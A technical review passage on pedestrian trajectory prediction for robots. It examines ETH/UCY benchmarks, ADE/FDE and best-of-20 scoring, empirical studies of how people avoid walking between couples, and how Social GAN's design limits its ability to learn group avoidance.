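# Socially acceptable pedestrian trajectory prediction: how learned models handle group avoidance and what the ADE and FDE metrics miss

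## What a pedestrian predictor does and how it is scored

Pedestrian trajectory prediction means estimating where people will walk in the next few seconds from where they have walked in the last few. A trajectory is a person's positions on the ground plane at regular time steps, usually every 0.4 seconds. Mobile robots and automated vehicles need these estimates to plan their own motion around people. Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) set out in *Social GAN* to generate "socially acceptable" trajectories, and many researchers have since pursued the same aim. Such trajectories follow unwritten rules such as giving way, keeping out of other people's personal space, and walking round a couple instead of between them. Yet researchers still rank their models mainly by the distance in metres between predicted and recorded paths.

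Suppose a robot is moving down a corridor at 0.7 metres per second, and a couple six metres away are walking towards it side by side at 1.3 metres per second. They will meet in three seconds. A robot that responds only to present positions won't react until the couple come within its safety distance. By then there may be no room left at the sides, and the widest free space ahead can be the gap between the two people. With a forecast of where both people will be in one, two and three seconds, the robot can pull over early.

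There is a little direct evidence that this helps. In *Social Graph Mamba*, Nguyen and Liu (2026) drove a small wheeled robot indoors among two to four people who walked in prearranged group patterns. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 66.7% of trials when its controller used people's present positions, and in 83.3% when it used predicted paths. With predicted paths, its average closest distance to a person also rose from 0.65 to 0.73 metres, but the trip took 38 seconds instead of 31. Nguyen and Liu report only ten trials, which could not produce either percentage (six or twelve could). It is plausible that prediction helps, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

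### The task and the data

In most papers, the model receives eight two-dimensional positions for each person, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. In the basic version, the input contains only positions, without video, a map, gaze direction or labels for who is walking with whom. The model also receives the tracks of the other people in the scene, so it can learn about couples and groups only from how people move relative to each other.

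The usual dataset is ETH/UCY, which consists of five short recordings, ETH, HOTEL, UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2, made with elevated cameras. They cover four places, since both ZARA recordings show the same street. Gupta and colleagues count 1,536 pedestrians in them. Other teams count more, probably because they clean and cut the tracks differently. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025), a review of 203 papers, reports 2,206 people in 54.5 minutes of film. An average frame holds about 15 people, and the density ranges from 0.15 people per square metre in ETH to 0.39 in UNIV, which is busy but far from a crush.

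Researchers train a model on four recordings, test it on the fifth, repeat this until each recording has served as the test, and average the five results. This is meant to test the model in a place that was absent from its training data. The two ZARA recordings only partly meet that aim because they show the same place, so when one is the test, the other is in the training data.

### ADE and FDE

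Two numbers summarise the errors. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions over all predicted steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. Write $p_i^t$ for the recorded position of person $i$ at step $t$, $\hat p_i^t$ for the predicted one, $T$ for the number of predicted steps and $M$ for the number of test trajectories:

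$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_i^t-p_i^t\rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert \hat p_i^T-p_i^T\rVert$$

If a model predicts a straight path but the person drifts sideways by another 0.1 metres at each of twelve steps, the errors are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.2 metres. The ADE is the mean of these errors, 0.65 metres, and the FDE is the last one, 1.2 metres. In many published results the FDE is also about twice the ADE, because small errors in direction or speed grow with each step.

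### One past, several futures

Suppose that half of the pedestrians who meet the couple head-on pass a metre to the left of the couple's midpoint, and the other half pass a metre to the right. If a model outputs a single path and is trained to minimise the squared distance to the recordings, its best prediction is the mean of the two paths, which runs straight between the couple, where nobody walked. Gupta and colleagues objected more generally that training earlier predictors on distance taught them the "average behavior", when several different behaviours would each be fine.

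A generative model takes random numbers as an extra input, so each draw predicts a different future for the same past. Since only one future took place, the convention is best-of-N scoring, which draws $N$ predictions, usually 20, and scores only the one closest to the recording.

$$\mathrm{minADE}_N=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\min_{n=1,\dots,N}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_i^{t,n}-p_i^t\rVert$$

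The minFDE is the smallest error at the last step among the sampled trajectories. Researchers score only the best sample even when the model outputs a full probability distribution. For example, the model in *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) outputs a two-dimensional Gaussian, but the evaluation still draws 20 samples from it and keeps the one closest to the true path.

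Best-of-N scores are much lower than scores for a single prediction, so a table should never list the two in the same column. With the same training, one version of Social GAN scored 0.74 / 1.54 metres (ADE / FDE, here and below) with one sample and 0.67 / 1.41 metres with the best of 20. The gap is far larger in *TIGFlow-GRPO* (Jing, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which reports 0.39 / 0.55 metres on the ETH recording for the best of 20 samples and 1.30 / 2.72 metres for the mean over all 20.

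Papers mix the two kinds of score anyway. Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026), in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, report 0.29 / 0.51 metres for a small network with, according to their text, one prediction per person. Their table sets this beside 0.58 / 1.18 for Social GAN, which is a best-of-20 figure. (A caption in the same paper describes a "best prediction" among sampled ones, so even the single-prediction label is a bit doubtful.)

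### From social forces to flow matching

The first widely used models had no training at all. In 1995 Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár proposed the social force model, which treats pedestrians as particles under pushes and pulls. In its basic form the acceleration of person $i$ is

$$\frac{d v_i}{dt}=\frac{v_i^0 e_i-v_i}{\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij}+\sum_{w} f_{iw}$$

The first term draws the person's velocity $v_i$ towards a preferred speed $v_i^0$ in the direction $e_i$ of the goal, over a relaxation time $\tau$. The term $f_{ij}$ pushes the person away from each other person $j$, more strongly as the gap shrinks, and $f_{iw}$ does the same for walls and obstacles. A computer steps the equation forward in time to obtain a path. Every term is easy to interpret, and Nguyen and Liu still used a version of the model to steer their robot in 2026. However, someone must set the constants by hand,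 and the basic equation has no term for two people walking together. It treats them as separate sources of repulsion with a weaker spot between them, so if they walk far enough apart, the forces can guide an oncoming walker between them.

Learned models took over with Social LSTM, which Alexandre Alahi and colleagues published in 2016. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. Social LSTM runs one per person and shares the summaries of neighbours within a grid around that person. Finet and colleagues credit it with a substantial cut in ADE relative to the social force model. It is unclear how much the sharing contributed, because in Gupta and colleagues' comparison Social LSTM scored 0.72 / 1.54 metres and a plain LSTM with no information about other people scored 0.70 / 1.52. Social GAN then added sampling, using a generator that proposes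 paths and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from recorded ones. Its best of 20 samples scored 0.58 / 1.18 or 0.61 / 1.21, depending on the variant.

Later families differ mostly in how they turn random numbers into paths. Variational models learn to compress recorded futures into a small random code. To predict, they draw codes that suit the observed past and decode each one into a path. Diffusion models learn to remove noise that the training procedure has added to recorded paths. To predict, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step. Finet and colleagues write that diffusion has rapidly overtaken the field, but that the standard version needs hundreds of steps per prediction, which is awkward on a robot. Flow matching trains a network to move noise towards a realistic path along a direct route, which takes fewer steps. One such model, MoFlow (2025), compresses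 the process into a single step. Transformers and graph networks, also common in this literature, are mainly ways of combining information across people and time, and they occur in all of these families.

### Where the scores stand

*SpecFlow* (Xu, Han and Zhou, November 2026) reports the lowest ETH/UCY scores in this literature. Its flow-matching model scores 0.15 / 0.22 metres for the best of 20 and has the lowest error in all five recordings. The figures below come from that paper's comparison, except for the Trajectron++ row, which is from Nguyen and Liu, and the TIGFlow-GRPO row, which is from Jing and colleagues.

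| Model | Year | Family | Best-of-20 ADE (m) | Best-of-20 FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 2018 | adversarial | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| Trajectron++ | 2020 | variational | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| SocialVAE | 2022 | variational | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| MID | 2022 | diffusion | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| LED | 2023 | diffusion | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| MoFlow | 2025 | flow matching | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| TIGFlow-GRPO | 2026 | flow matching | 0.20 | 0.31 |
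| SpecFlow | 2026 | flow matching | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Most of the progress came early. From 2022 until SpecFlow, the leading models scored within two or three centimetres of each other, regardless of family. Differences that small make it hard to rank the models, because even MoFlow's average varies between papers, from 0.20 / 0.32 in Xu and colleagues' table to 0.21 / 0.34 in Jing and colleagues'.

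SpecFlow's lead is too large to dismiss that way. The model generates a person's future accelerations as a sum of slow and fast oscillations, then adds them up over time from the last observed state to get velocities and positions. When Xu and colleagues replaced this representation with ordinary positions and kept the rest, the score was 0.18 / 0.28, still better than every other model in their table, so the representation accounts for only part of the gain. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead campus recordings, SpecFlow comes third on ADE and fourth on FDE in the same paper. Nguyen and Liu report lower errors on that dataset than any model in that comparison, using a network with unremarkable results on ETH/UCY (0.23 / 0.37).

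These scores are usually compared with a constant-velocity baseline, which repeats the person's last observed step twelve times. It needs no training and ignores everyone else. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found that a single prediction from this baseline had an ADE / FDE of 0.39 / 0.83 metres, compared with 0.44 / 0.91 for the best single-prediction network they tested. To compare the baseline with sampling models, they drew 20 such lines, turning each by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. The best of 20 scored 0.28 / 0.56, against 0.32 / 0.60 for a trained Social GAN. These are averages across recordings, and Social GAN did better on the three from UCY but worse on ETH and HOTEL.

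Newer models beat the straight line under best-of-20 scoring, and SpecFlow roughly halves the straight line's error, though the comparison is inexact because Schöller and colleagues also counted tracks that end before the twelfth step, which lowers the errors. The straight line can still be more accurate than a single random sample from a newer model. On the ETH recording, the constant-velocity prediction has an ADE of 0.58 metres, less than half the 1.30 metres that Jing and colleagues report for the average sample of their flow-matching model. On these figures, a planner that picked one of those samples at random would do worse on average than one that assumed everyone keeps walking straight.

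### Recordings and robots

All of these scores come from open-loop testing, which compares predictions with a recording of people whose movements the model could not affect. In closed-loop testing, such as Nguyen and Liu's indoor trials, a robot acts on the predictions, and researchers measure whether it arrives, how long it takes and how close it comes to people. People adjust to the robot, and its next forecast starts from their adjusted positions, so an early mistake can change everything after it. The input is also worse, because a robot's cameras lose sight of people behind each other and confuse one person with another, whereas ETH/UCY supplies clean tracks.

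Finet and colleagues argue that a predictor is useful to a robot only insofar as it improves closed-loop behaviour. Model builders have begun to acknowledge this when reporting their own results. For example, *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) presents its best-of-20 results as a complement to closed-loop evaluation, not a replacement for it.

Models with the same accuracy score can differ greatly in computing time. Nguyen and Liu's network and an older transformer model, AgentFormer, both have a best-of-20 ADE of 0.23 metres on ETH/UCY. In Nguyen and Liu's timing, their network takes about 4 milliseconds for a scene with fifty people. AgentFormer takes about 13 seconds, so its forecast arrives after the 4.8 seconds it covers have passed.

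## Deciding who forms a group and what counts as avoiding it

A viewer can easily see on a plot of one scene whether a predicted path goes around a couple or between them. Counting such cases across a whole recording requires explicit rules for who belongs to a group, how much space the group occupies, and when an outsider has entered that space. Researchers define these rules differently, so a path that counts as avoidance under one set can count as an intrusion under another.

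The rules also have to distinguish group avoidance, an outsider's choice to walk around a group rather than through it, from group cohesion, the tendency of a group's members to stay together while walking. A model can learn cohesion without avoidance. For example, it may correctly predict that a couple will stay side by side for the next 4.8 seconds, but also predict that an oncoming pedestrian will walk between them. Cohesion is probably easier to learn, since most groups show it at nearly every step, while avoidance appears only when an outsider comes near.

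### Who belongs together

The most trusted way to identify groups is to have people watch the video. *Life-cycle Modeling and the Walking Behavior of the Pedestrian-Group* (Albeaik, Alrished and Alsallum, 2025) defines a group as pedestrians whom a human inspector would identify as one from how they walk. Coders agree well on this. *Ecological Data Reveal Imbalances in Collision Avoidance Due to Groups' Social Interaction* (Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues, 2024) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) between two coders who labelled groups in an underground street in Osaka. The coders agreed less on how intensely each pair was interacting, which they rated from 0 to 3 without written guidelines (Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.67).

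*The Group Interaction Field for Learning and Explaining Pedestrian Anticipation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses more detailed labels, which distinguish families from acquaintances, and touching from talking or eye contact. Coders choose these labels using age, clothing, gestures and gaze, none of which are available to a predictor whose only input is positions.

A robot has no human coder to label groups, so it must find them itself. *Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments* (Wang, Mavrogiannis and Steinfeld, 2021) uses DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, for a simulated robot that plans its route round groups. The algorithm treats two people as neighbours if their positions, headings and speeds are similar, with a separate threshold for each. It starts a group with someone who has enough neighbours, adds those neighbours, then adds their neighbours,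 and continues until nobody new qualifies. It classes anyone left over as walking alone.

Membership can therefore pass along a chain, so two people at opposite ends of a row may end up in one group because each is close to somebody in the middle. On a busy pavement, where everyone walks the same way at about the same speed, a row of strangers can count as a group. But two friends who step apart to pass a lamp post may stop counting as a group for a second. Wang, Mavrogiannis and Steinfeld accept grouping people who merely move alike, which is reasonable for a robot looking for a clear route. It works less well for judging whether a model's predicted paths go around couples, because the count would include intrusions into groups that don't exist.

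Real groups also form and dissolve. Albeaik and colleagues distinguish cohesive groups, groups that have temporarily loosened, and groups in transition, whose members are coming together or parting. They track the group's radius, the distance from its centre to the farthest member. In the recordings they studied most closely, the radius stayed small and nearly constant in cohesive groups, rose temporarily when a passing outsider loosened the group, and had no clear limit in groups that were forming or splitting up. It would make little sense to count a predicted path as socially unacceptable because it ran between two people who had already parted.

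### How much space a group holds

The anthropologist Edward Hall coined the word "proxemics" in the 1960s for the study of how people use the space around them. Hall described four zones around a person, called intimate, personal, social and public, with the first three ending at roughly 0.45, 1.2 and 3.7 metres for the Americans he observed. Albeaik, Alsallum and Alrished (2025), in *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group*, propose that a group acquires zones of its own, which outsiders respect as they would a person's. They approximate these zones with two shapes. Write $x_h$ for the position of member $h$ at a given moment and $n$ for the number of members. The centre and radius are

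$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n}x_h \qquad\qquad R=\max_h \lVert x_h-c\rVert$$

The tighter zone is the convex hull of the members' positions, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. The wider zone is the circle with centre $c$ and radius $R$, which always contains the hull. Wang, Mavrogiannis and Steinfeld use a larger shape, the convex hull of the members' personal spaces, with each space modelled as an asymmetric two-dimensional Gaussian. A Gaussian has no edge, so the modeller must choose a cutoff, which determines how closely an outsider can pass the group without intruding.

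The plain hull works poorly when a group has only two members, as most do. The hull of two points is a line segment with no area, so an outsider's recorded position will almost never lie in it, even if the outsider walks straight between the pair. Albeaik and colleagues define an intrusion as an outsider's position falling inside the zone at some moment. Taken literally, that definition would record someone who walked between a pair as entering the circle but not the hull.

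The circle can also miss someone who walks between two group members. Suppose a couple walk 0.8 metres apart at 1.3 metres per second and someone comes towards them at the same speed. Relative to the couple, this person moves 1.04 metres between samples taken every 0.4 seconds, while the circle is only 0.8 metres across. Even among people who pass exactly midway between the couple, about one in four would have no recorded position inside the circle. A safer test checks whether the outsider's path, relative to the couple, crosses the line between them at any time between samples.

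### Intrusions in two recordings

Albeaik and colleagues counted intrusions in the ETH recording, which they call ETH-Univ, and in GVEII, a denser recording from a shopping arcade in Milan. They counted each group once, over the whole time it was in view, recording whether an outsider ever entered its hull or, if not, its circle. They also hand-labelled the intrusions for which the outsider was hardly to blame, because the group was forming or splitting up, its members caused the intrusion (for example, by passing a slower walker on both sides), or the intruder belonged to another group.

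| Situation | ETH-Univ: hull | ETH-Univ: circle only | ETH-Univ: no intrusion | GVEII: hull | GVEII: circle only | GVEII: no intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group in transition | 2 | 0 | – | 10 | 1 | – |
| Group brought it about | 1 | 1 | – | 5 | 8 | – |
| Two groups met | 1 | 0 | – | 4 | 1 | – |
| All other cases | 1 | 3 | 50 | 4 | 15 | 158 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 50 | 23 | 25 | 158 |

Without the first three rows, ETH-Univ has 54 observations. Outsiders stayed out in 50 of them (93%), entered the circle in three and entered the hull in one. In GVEII, they stayed out in 158 of 177 (89%), entered the circle in 15 and entered the hull in four. Of the 28 hull intrusions in the two recordings, 23 are in the excluded rows, so hull intrusions seldom involved a lone outsider walking through a settled group. The intrusions were also brief. Even for groups whose hull somebody entered, all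 outsiders were beyond the circle for about 70 to 80% of the time.

Albeaik and colleagues infer a social norm from these frequencies. They assume that people mostly obey norms, so whatever people do often must be acceptable, and whatever they could do but rarely do, even when it might be the best route, must be unacceptable. But it is hard to establish that they could have done it. The paper's conclusion puts intrusions at less than 10% "of the encounters", but the counts are of groups, and the table does not show how many outsiders were ever on course to walk through one. A group that crossed an empty pavement counts as "no intrusion", just like a group that five people went out of their way to avoid. Albeaik and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis also leaves out crowd density, visibility and narrow passages.

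Density looks important. The same paper extends the count to other recordings with automatic labels. There was no intrusion for 95% of the 41 groups in HOTEL, 84% of 61 in ETH-Univ and 76% of 207 in GVEII, but only 51% of the 115 groups in Student003, which belongs to UNIV, the densest part of ETH/UCY. By the frequency rule, entering a group's space would be close to normal behaviour among those students. A simpler explanation is that they had less room. (The automatic sorting of intrusions by cause is too crude to settle this. On ETH-Univ, the rule for spotting intrusions by another group has an estimated accuracy of 93%. By the hand labels, a rule that never spotted any would have been right for 58 of 59 groups.)

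### Where the outsider was heading

To distinguish avoidance from chance, researchers need to estimate where the outsider would have gone if the group hadn't been there. Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues (2023) estimated this in *Social aspects of collision avoidance* for head-on meetings between lone walkers and pairs at two sites in Japan. Coders had labelled 816 groups at one site by relationship (couples, colleagues, families or friends) and 859 at the other by intensity of interaction.

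The calculation treats the pair's centre as fixed and follows the outsider's motion relative to it. Let $r(t)$ be the outsider's relative position, $v(t)$ the relative velocity, and $t'$ the moment when the outsider enters a window extending four metres from the centre in each direction. Then

$$r_b=\frac{\lVert r(t')\times v(t')\rVert}{\lVert v(t')\rVert} \qquad\qquad r_0=\min_t \lVert r(t)\rVert$$

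The distance $r_b$ is how close the outsider would have come to the pair's centre by continuing in a straight line, and $r_0$ is how close the outsider actually came. If neither party gives way, the two distances are equal. To compare different kinds of pair, Gregorj and colleagues divide both distances by the average gap between partners in that kind of pair. If the pair walk side by side, a scaled $r_b$ below 0.5 means the straight line runs between them.

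For non-interacting pairs, $r_0$ was about equal to $r_b$ at every distance, showing no sign of avoidance on average. For interacting pairs, $r_0$ was clearly larger when the straight line led through them. Couples and friends also got more clearance than colleagues and families. These differences disappeared when the outsider was already going to pass well to the side, as one would expect if they reflect avoidance.

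The basic social force model doesn't easily explain this, because in it two people at the same positions repel an outsider equally whether they are deep in conversation or ignoring each other. But Gregorj and colleagues point out another possible explanation, which is that closely bonded pairs leave a narrower gap that is physically harder to walk through. *Intrinsic group behaviour II*, another analysis of pedestrians in Osaka, describes couples as walking very close together and abreast, and colleagues as keeping farther apart. Dividing by the average gap doesn't remove the problem, because a person needs the same room to pass however far apart the pair are.

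The result for families may depend partly on how intrusion is defined. Gregorj and colleagues count an intrusion whenever the scaled $r_0$ is below 1, meaning the outsider comes closer to the pair's centre than the usual distance between the two members. If the pair is in single file, this definition also counts someone who passes alongside them. Most families in the data were a parent and child, who often don't walk abreast, so some of the intrusions counted for families may have been ordinary passing.

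Both quantities describe the combined effort of the two parties. Gregorj and colleagues (2024) separated each party's contribution by measuring how far each person strayed from a straight line in the direction of their first half-second of movement. In 609 head-on encounters, lone walkers deviated more than they did with nobody nearby, while pairs absorbed in interaction hardly changed course. The lone walker therefore does most of the avoiding, and a predictor that splits the adjustment evenly will misplace both parties.

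Whether outsiders notice that a pair is talking and make extra room is less certain. Their deviations varied with the pair's level of interaction, but not significantly, and only 45 of the 609 encounters involved a pair with no interaction. The corridor was also nearly empty, with an average of 0.04 people per square metre, about a quarter of the density in ETH.

### Staged conversations

Experimenters can also fix the gap between two people and change only what they are doing. Such field experiments date from the early 1970s, when the psychologists Allan Cheyne and Michael Efran, and separately Eric Knowles, placed people in corridors and watched whether passers-by walked between them. In a later experiment, described in *Territorial influences on the permeability of group spatial boundaries*, Schiavo, Kobashi and colleagues had 186 women students at an American college come across two women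 interacting in a corridor. More of the students walked between the pair in a dormitory than in a classroom building, and the difference was smaller when no obstacles narrowed the corridor.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Invisible walls* (Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 4,911 people on a Californian campus. In one, 99 students were told that the study was about visual memory and walked to a mural. On the way back they had to pass the entrance to an outdoor hallway. All 26 students who found the entrance empty walked straight through, and all 22 who found two chairs there, 1.5 metres apart, walked between them. Only 6 of 51 walked between two women facing each other at the same distance. This is strong evidence that a social rule can stop people from walking through a gap they would readily use between objects.

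The other experiments took place on busy paths, where actors changed their behaviour on a schedule. Terwilliger and colleagues report the odds of walking between the actors, which are the number of people who did so divided by the number who went round. Among the 1,861 passers-by analysed, the odds fell to about a third when the actors looked at each other instead of at their phones, and to about half when they talked instead of standing silent. Talking made no further difference if they were already looking at each other. Standing 1.5 metres apart instead of 3 cut the odds to about a seventeenth, though part of that drop must be because a narrower gap lies in fewer people's way.

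Body direction also affected whether people walked between two others. In an experiment with 686 passers-by, two women stood three metres apart, and the odds of someone walking between them were about 34 times lower when the women faced each other than when they stood back to back. People may just dislike being looked at, so a further experiment replaced one of the two actors with a sign or a mural. When the remaining actor looked at a phone, people walked through much more readily than between two actors on their phones. When the actor looked at an information sign, people were about as reluctant to walk through as they were between two people looking at each other. None of the group spaces described above would cover the gap between a reader and a sign.

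Passers-by also copied each other. The odds of walking between the actors were 2.8 times as high if somebody else had done so in the previous five seconds, after allowing for crowding and time of day. In one episode, 22 people went round two silent actors, then three walked between them, and 12 of the next 19 did the same. It is hard to say how much of this is a weakened norm and how much is just following the person in front. A predictor's early error about one person can therefore affect its forecasts for everyone behind.

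These findings show a limit of any position-only model. The actors stood in the same places whether they were looking at each other or at their phones, so such a model would receive identical inputs and make identical predictions for both situations, even though people behave very differently in them. Standing pairs are also harder to cluster by motion, because a person who isn't moving has no heading. Walking pairs reveal more through their speed and spacing, but the odds measured around standing actors on one campus may not apply to walking pairs or to other countries.

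### What the training recordings contain

ETH/UCY contains few examples from which a model could learn group avoidance. The automatic count by Albeaik and colleagues covers three of its sources, ETH, HOTEL and Student003, but not the ZARA recordings. GVEII is not part of ETH/UCY. The three sources together contain 217 groups, and in HOTEL only about two groups had any intrusion. Researchers usually cut each track into many overlapping windows, so the number of training examples looks far larger than the number of groups they come from.

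Training data meant to show good behaviour should contain few intrusions into groups. A model can learn to go round a couple from examples of people doing so. But most of the time nobody was on course to walk through a group, and a model can't learn avoidance from those parts of the data. Where people did go round a couple, the training data doesn't identify the couple as the reason for the detour, which is one motive for building groups into the model explicitly.

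The small numbers also make testing difficult. The one hull intrusion in 54 observations from ETH-Univ gives a rate of 1.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 10%. If a model sent outsiders through 5% of those groups, it would produce about three intrusions where the recording has one, which is too small a difference to show whether the model intrudes more often than real pedestrians do. The 609 encounters from Osaka would make a better test, because in each of them a lone walker was heading towards or close to a pair.

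## Training a generative adversarial model to predict acceptable paths

The usual training procedure has no rule that other pedestrians should walk around couples, so a model that predicts such detours has learned them from the recorded paths. Social GAN is a convenient model for studying how that could happen because it has few parts, and later adversarial predictors reuse most of them.

Social GAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to produce paths that the discriminator misclassifies as recorded ones. Gupta and colleagues wrote that the discriminator would "ideally learn subtle social interaction rules" and classify unacceptable paths as fake. Whether it can do so depends on the information it receives.

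### From past steps to a predicted path

The generator begins with an encoder, an LSTM that turns one person's observed track into a short list of numbers. Everyone in the scene gets their own copy with the same weights. Write $\Delta x_i^t$ for person $i$'s displacement since the previous time step and $\phi$ for a small embedding layer. The encoder computes

$$h_i^t=\mathrm{LSTM}\big(h_i^{t-1},\,\phi(\Delta x_i^t)\big)$$

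and keeps the last value, $h_i$, which has 16 components in the paper. The paper gives the input as the person's position, but *This blog is an open source code analysis of the paper* (2022), a Chinese walk-through of the code, shows that the program feeds in displacements. So $h_i$ describes how someone has been walking and contains nothing about where they are.

Locations enter through the pooling module, which condenses the whole scene into one summary for each person. To build the summary for person $i$, it takes every person $j$ in turn, joins $j$'s position relative to $i$ to $j$'s encoding, and passes the result through a small network $f$. This produces one vector for each $j$, and the summary keeps the largest value found in each component:

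$$P_i=\max_{j}\,f\big(\phi'(x_j-x_i),\,h_j\big)$$

The summary has the same length for three people as for thirty and does not depend on the order in which they are listed. Unlike Social LSTM's grid, it has no cutoff distance.

When someone walks towards a couple, $f$ processes each partner separately, so it cannot detect that they are together. Later layers have to infer this from the summary. For example, one component might be high whenever somebody is approaching slightly to the left, and another whenever somebody is approaching slightly to the right. If both are high, the decoder could learn to treat the gap as closed. But two strangers in the same positions would produce the same two high values, and the decoder could not distinguish them from a couple unless other components carried enough detail to compare their speeds and directions. A long summary could hold that detail, but the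 sample training script uses 32 components to summarise all the pedestrians together.

A third small network, $\gamma$, merges the summary with the person's own encoding, and the model appends a vector $z$ of random numbers:

$$d_i^0=\big[\gamma(P_i,\,h_i),\;z\big]$$

This is the starting state of the decoder, a second LSTM. It outputs one displacement at a time, using each as its next input, until it has produced twelve. Each new $z$ gives a new sample.

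### Pooling once or at every step

The paper is inconsistent about how often the pooling module runs. The text says that the decoder receives the pooled summary only once, at the start, but the decoder equations compute a new summary at every step from the decoders' current states.

The experiments almost certainly pooled only once. Gupta and colleagues attribute the model's speed (0.15 seconds for a twelve-step prediction, against 2.61 for Social LSTM) to not pooling at each step. In the code's notes, Gupta and Johnson (2018) list pooling at every step as an option that is off by default, and their sample script leaves it off. The decoder class has the option switched on, however, so anyone reusing the code should check the setting. Each trained model stores its own settings, which a script in the release can print.

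With a single pooling, each person's decoder gets no new information about the others during the 4.8-second prediction. If a walker and a couple start six metres apart and move towards each other at 1.3 metres per second each, they meet after 2.3 seconds, around the sixth predicted step. The walker's decoder is then still using information about the couple from the start of the prediction. It can still begin a detour at once, but if the model also predicts that the couple will step aside, the walker's decoder doesn't receive that prediction, and both parties may move to the same side.

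Sharing random numbers partly solves the coordination problem. Gupta and Johnson's code can give everyone in a scene the same $z$ or give each person a different one. The decoders can learn to coordinate through a shared $z$. For example, some values could mean that everybody keeps right. The documented default is a separate $z$ for each person, though the sample script uses a shared one. In one of the paper's examples, Gupta and colleagues describe a person who turns suddenly and another who slows down "in response". If the model pooled once, the second person's decoder had no information about the predicted turn, so the match came from a shared $z$, the starting positions, or chance.

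### What the discriminator receives

The discriminator has its own LSTM encoder, which reads one person's full track (the observed steps followed by the recorded or predicted ones). A small network then converts the encoder's final state into a score. Gupta and Johnson confirm in their notes that the paper's version treats each trajectory independently. In the code, the input is again a series of displacements.

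If one person walks straight across an empty square and another takes the same steps through the middle of a couple, the discriminator receives identical inputs and must give both paths the same score, however long it trains. It can learn that people turn at plausible speeds and that a certain share of them swerve, but not that a swerve belongs where a couple is in the way. A generator could therefore score well by producing the right number of detours in the wrong places.

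Kothari and Alahi (2022) reach the same diagnosis in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*. Their table of earlier designs marks whether each model's generator and discriminator handle interactions between people at every time step. Social GAN has a cross for both, because its generator uses the neighbours' positions only once and its discriminator doesn't use them at all.

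Gupta and Johnson write that they switched to a "global" discriminator for the released version of Social GAN with pooling. This discriminator combines information across people before scoring, pooling once from everyone's starting positions. It could therefore in principle penalise cutting through a couple, which the discriminator described in the paper could not. The released version has lower errors than the published one, but the errors of the released model without pooling fell by about as much, so the new discriminator is probably not the reason.

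### What each loss corrects

Write $X_i$ for a person's observed track, $Y_i$ for the recorded future and $\hat Y_i$ for a predicted one. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that a path is real, and the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(X_i,Y_i)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(X_i,\hat Y_i)\big)\big]$$

Gupta and colleagues add a second training signal because the generator tended to produce an average path and changed it very little when $z$ changed. Their variety loss draws $k$ predictions, measures each one's distance from the recording, and penalises only the smallest:

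$$L_{\text{variety}}=\min_{n=1,\dots,k}\;\big\lVert Y_i-\hat Y_i^{(n)}\big\rVert_2$$

An ordinary distance loss heavily penalises a sample that passes a couple on the left when the recorded person went right. The variety loss removes that penalty, so the samples can spread over both sides, but it also removes any penalty for bad samples. In the earlier example, people pass a metre to the left or right of a couple's midpoint. If 20 samples are spaced 0.2 metres apart, from 1.9 metres left to 1.9 metres right, the closest one misses by only 0.1 metres whichever side the person chose. If the partners are 0.8 metres apart, four of the samples run between them without increasing the variety loss.

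The discriminator has to remove those four samples, but in the published design it has no information about the couple. The model can therefore learn group avoidance only from examples where a recorded person walked around a couple. In these examples, the pooled summary describes the couple and the variety loss pulls the best sample towards the detour. Over many of them, the generator may learn to associate couples with detours. Nothing in the training penalises the remaining samples for passing through the gap.

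The discriminator's contribution also looks modest in other experiments. In *Adversarial Loss for Human Trajectory Prediction*, Kothari and Alahi (2019) trained Social GAN on 500 nearly straight paths. It reproduced them when trained with both losses, but not with the adversarial loss alone. They then varied the weight of the two losses on real recordings, with $k=1$, which turns the variety loss into an ordinary distance loss. On the ETH recording, ADE / FDE was 0.96 / 1.97 metres with nearly all the weight on distance, 0.90 / 1.83 with a tenth of the weight on distance, and 4.20 / 8.35 with none. So the discriminator slightly improved predictions when combined with the distance loss, but could not train the generator adequately by itself.

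Kothari and Alahi suspected that the discriminator's LSTM was the problem, because corrections have to pass back through it to reach the predicted path. They replaced it with a network that reads the whole path at once, and the model then learned the straight lines. On real recordings the change made little difference. Averaged over the five recordings, the best of three samples had an ADE of 0.53 metres with the new discriminator and 0.54 metres with the old one.

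### Two pictures of groups

Social GAN did slightly worse on ADE and FDE with pooling than without it. Gupta and colleagues therefore defend pooling with pictures, two of which involve groups.

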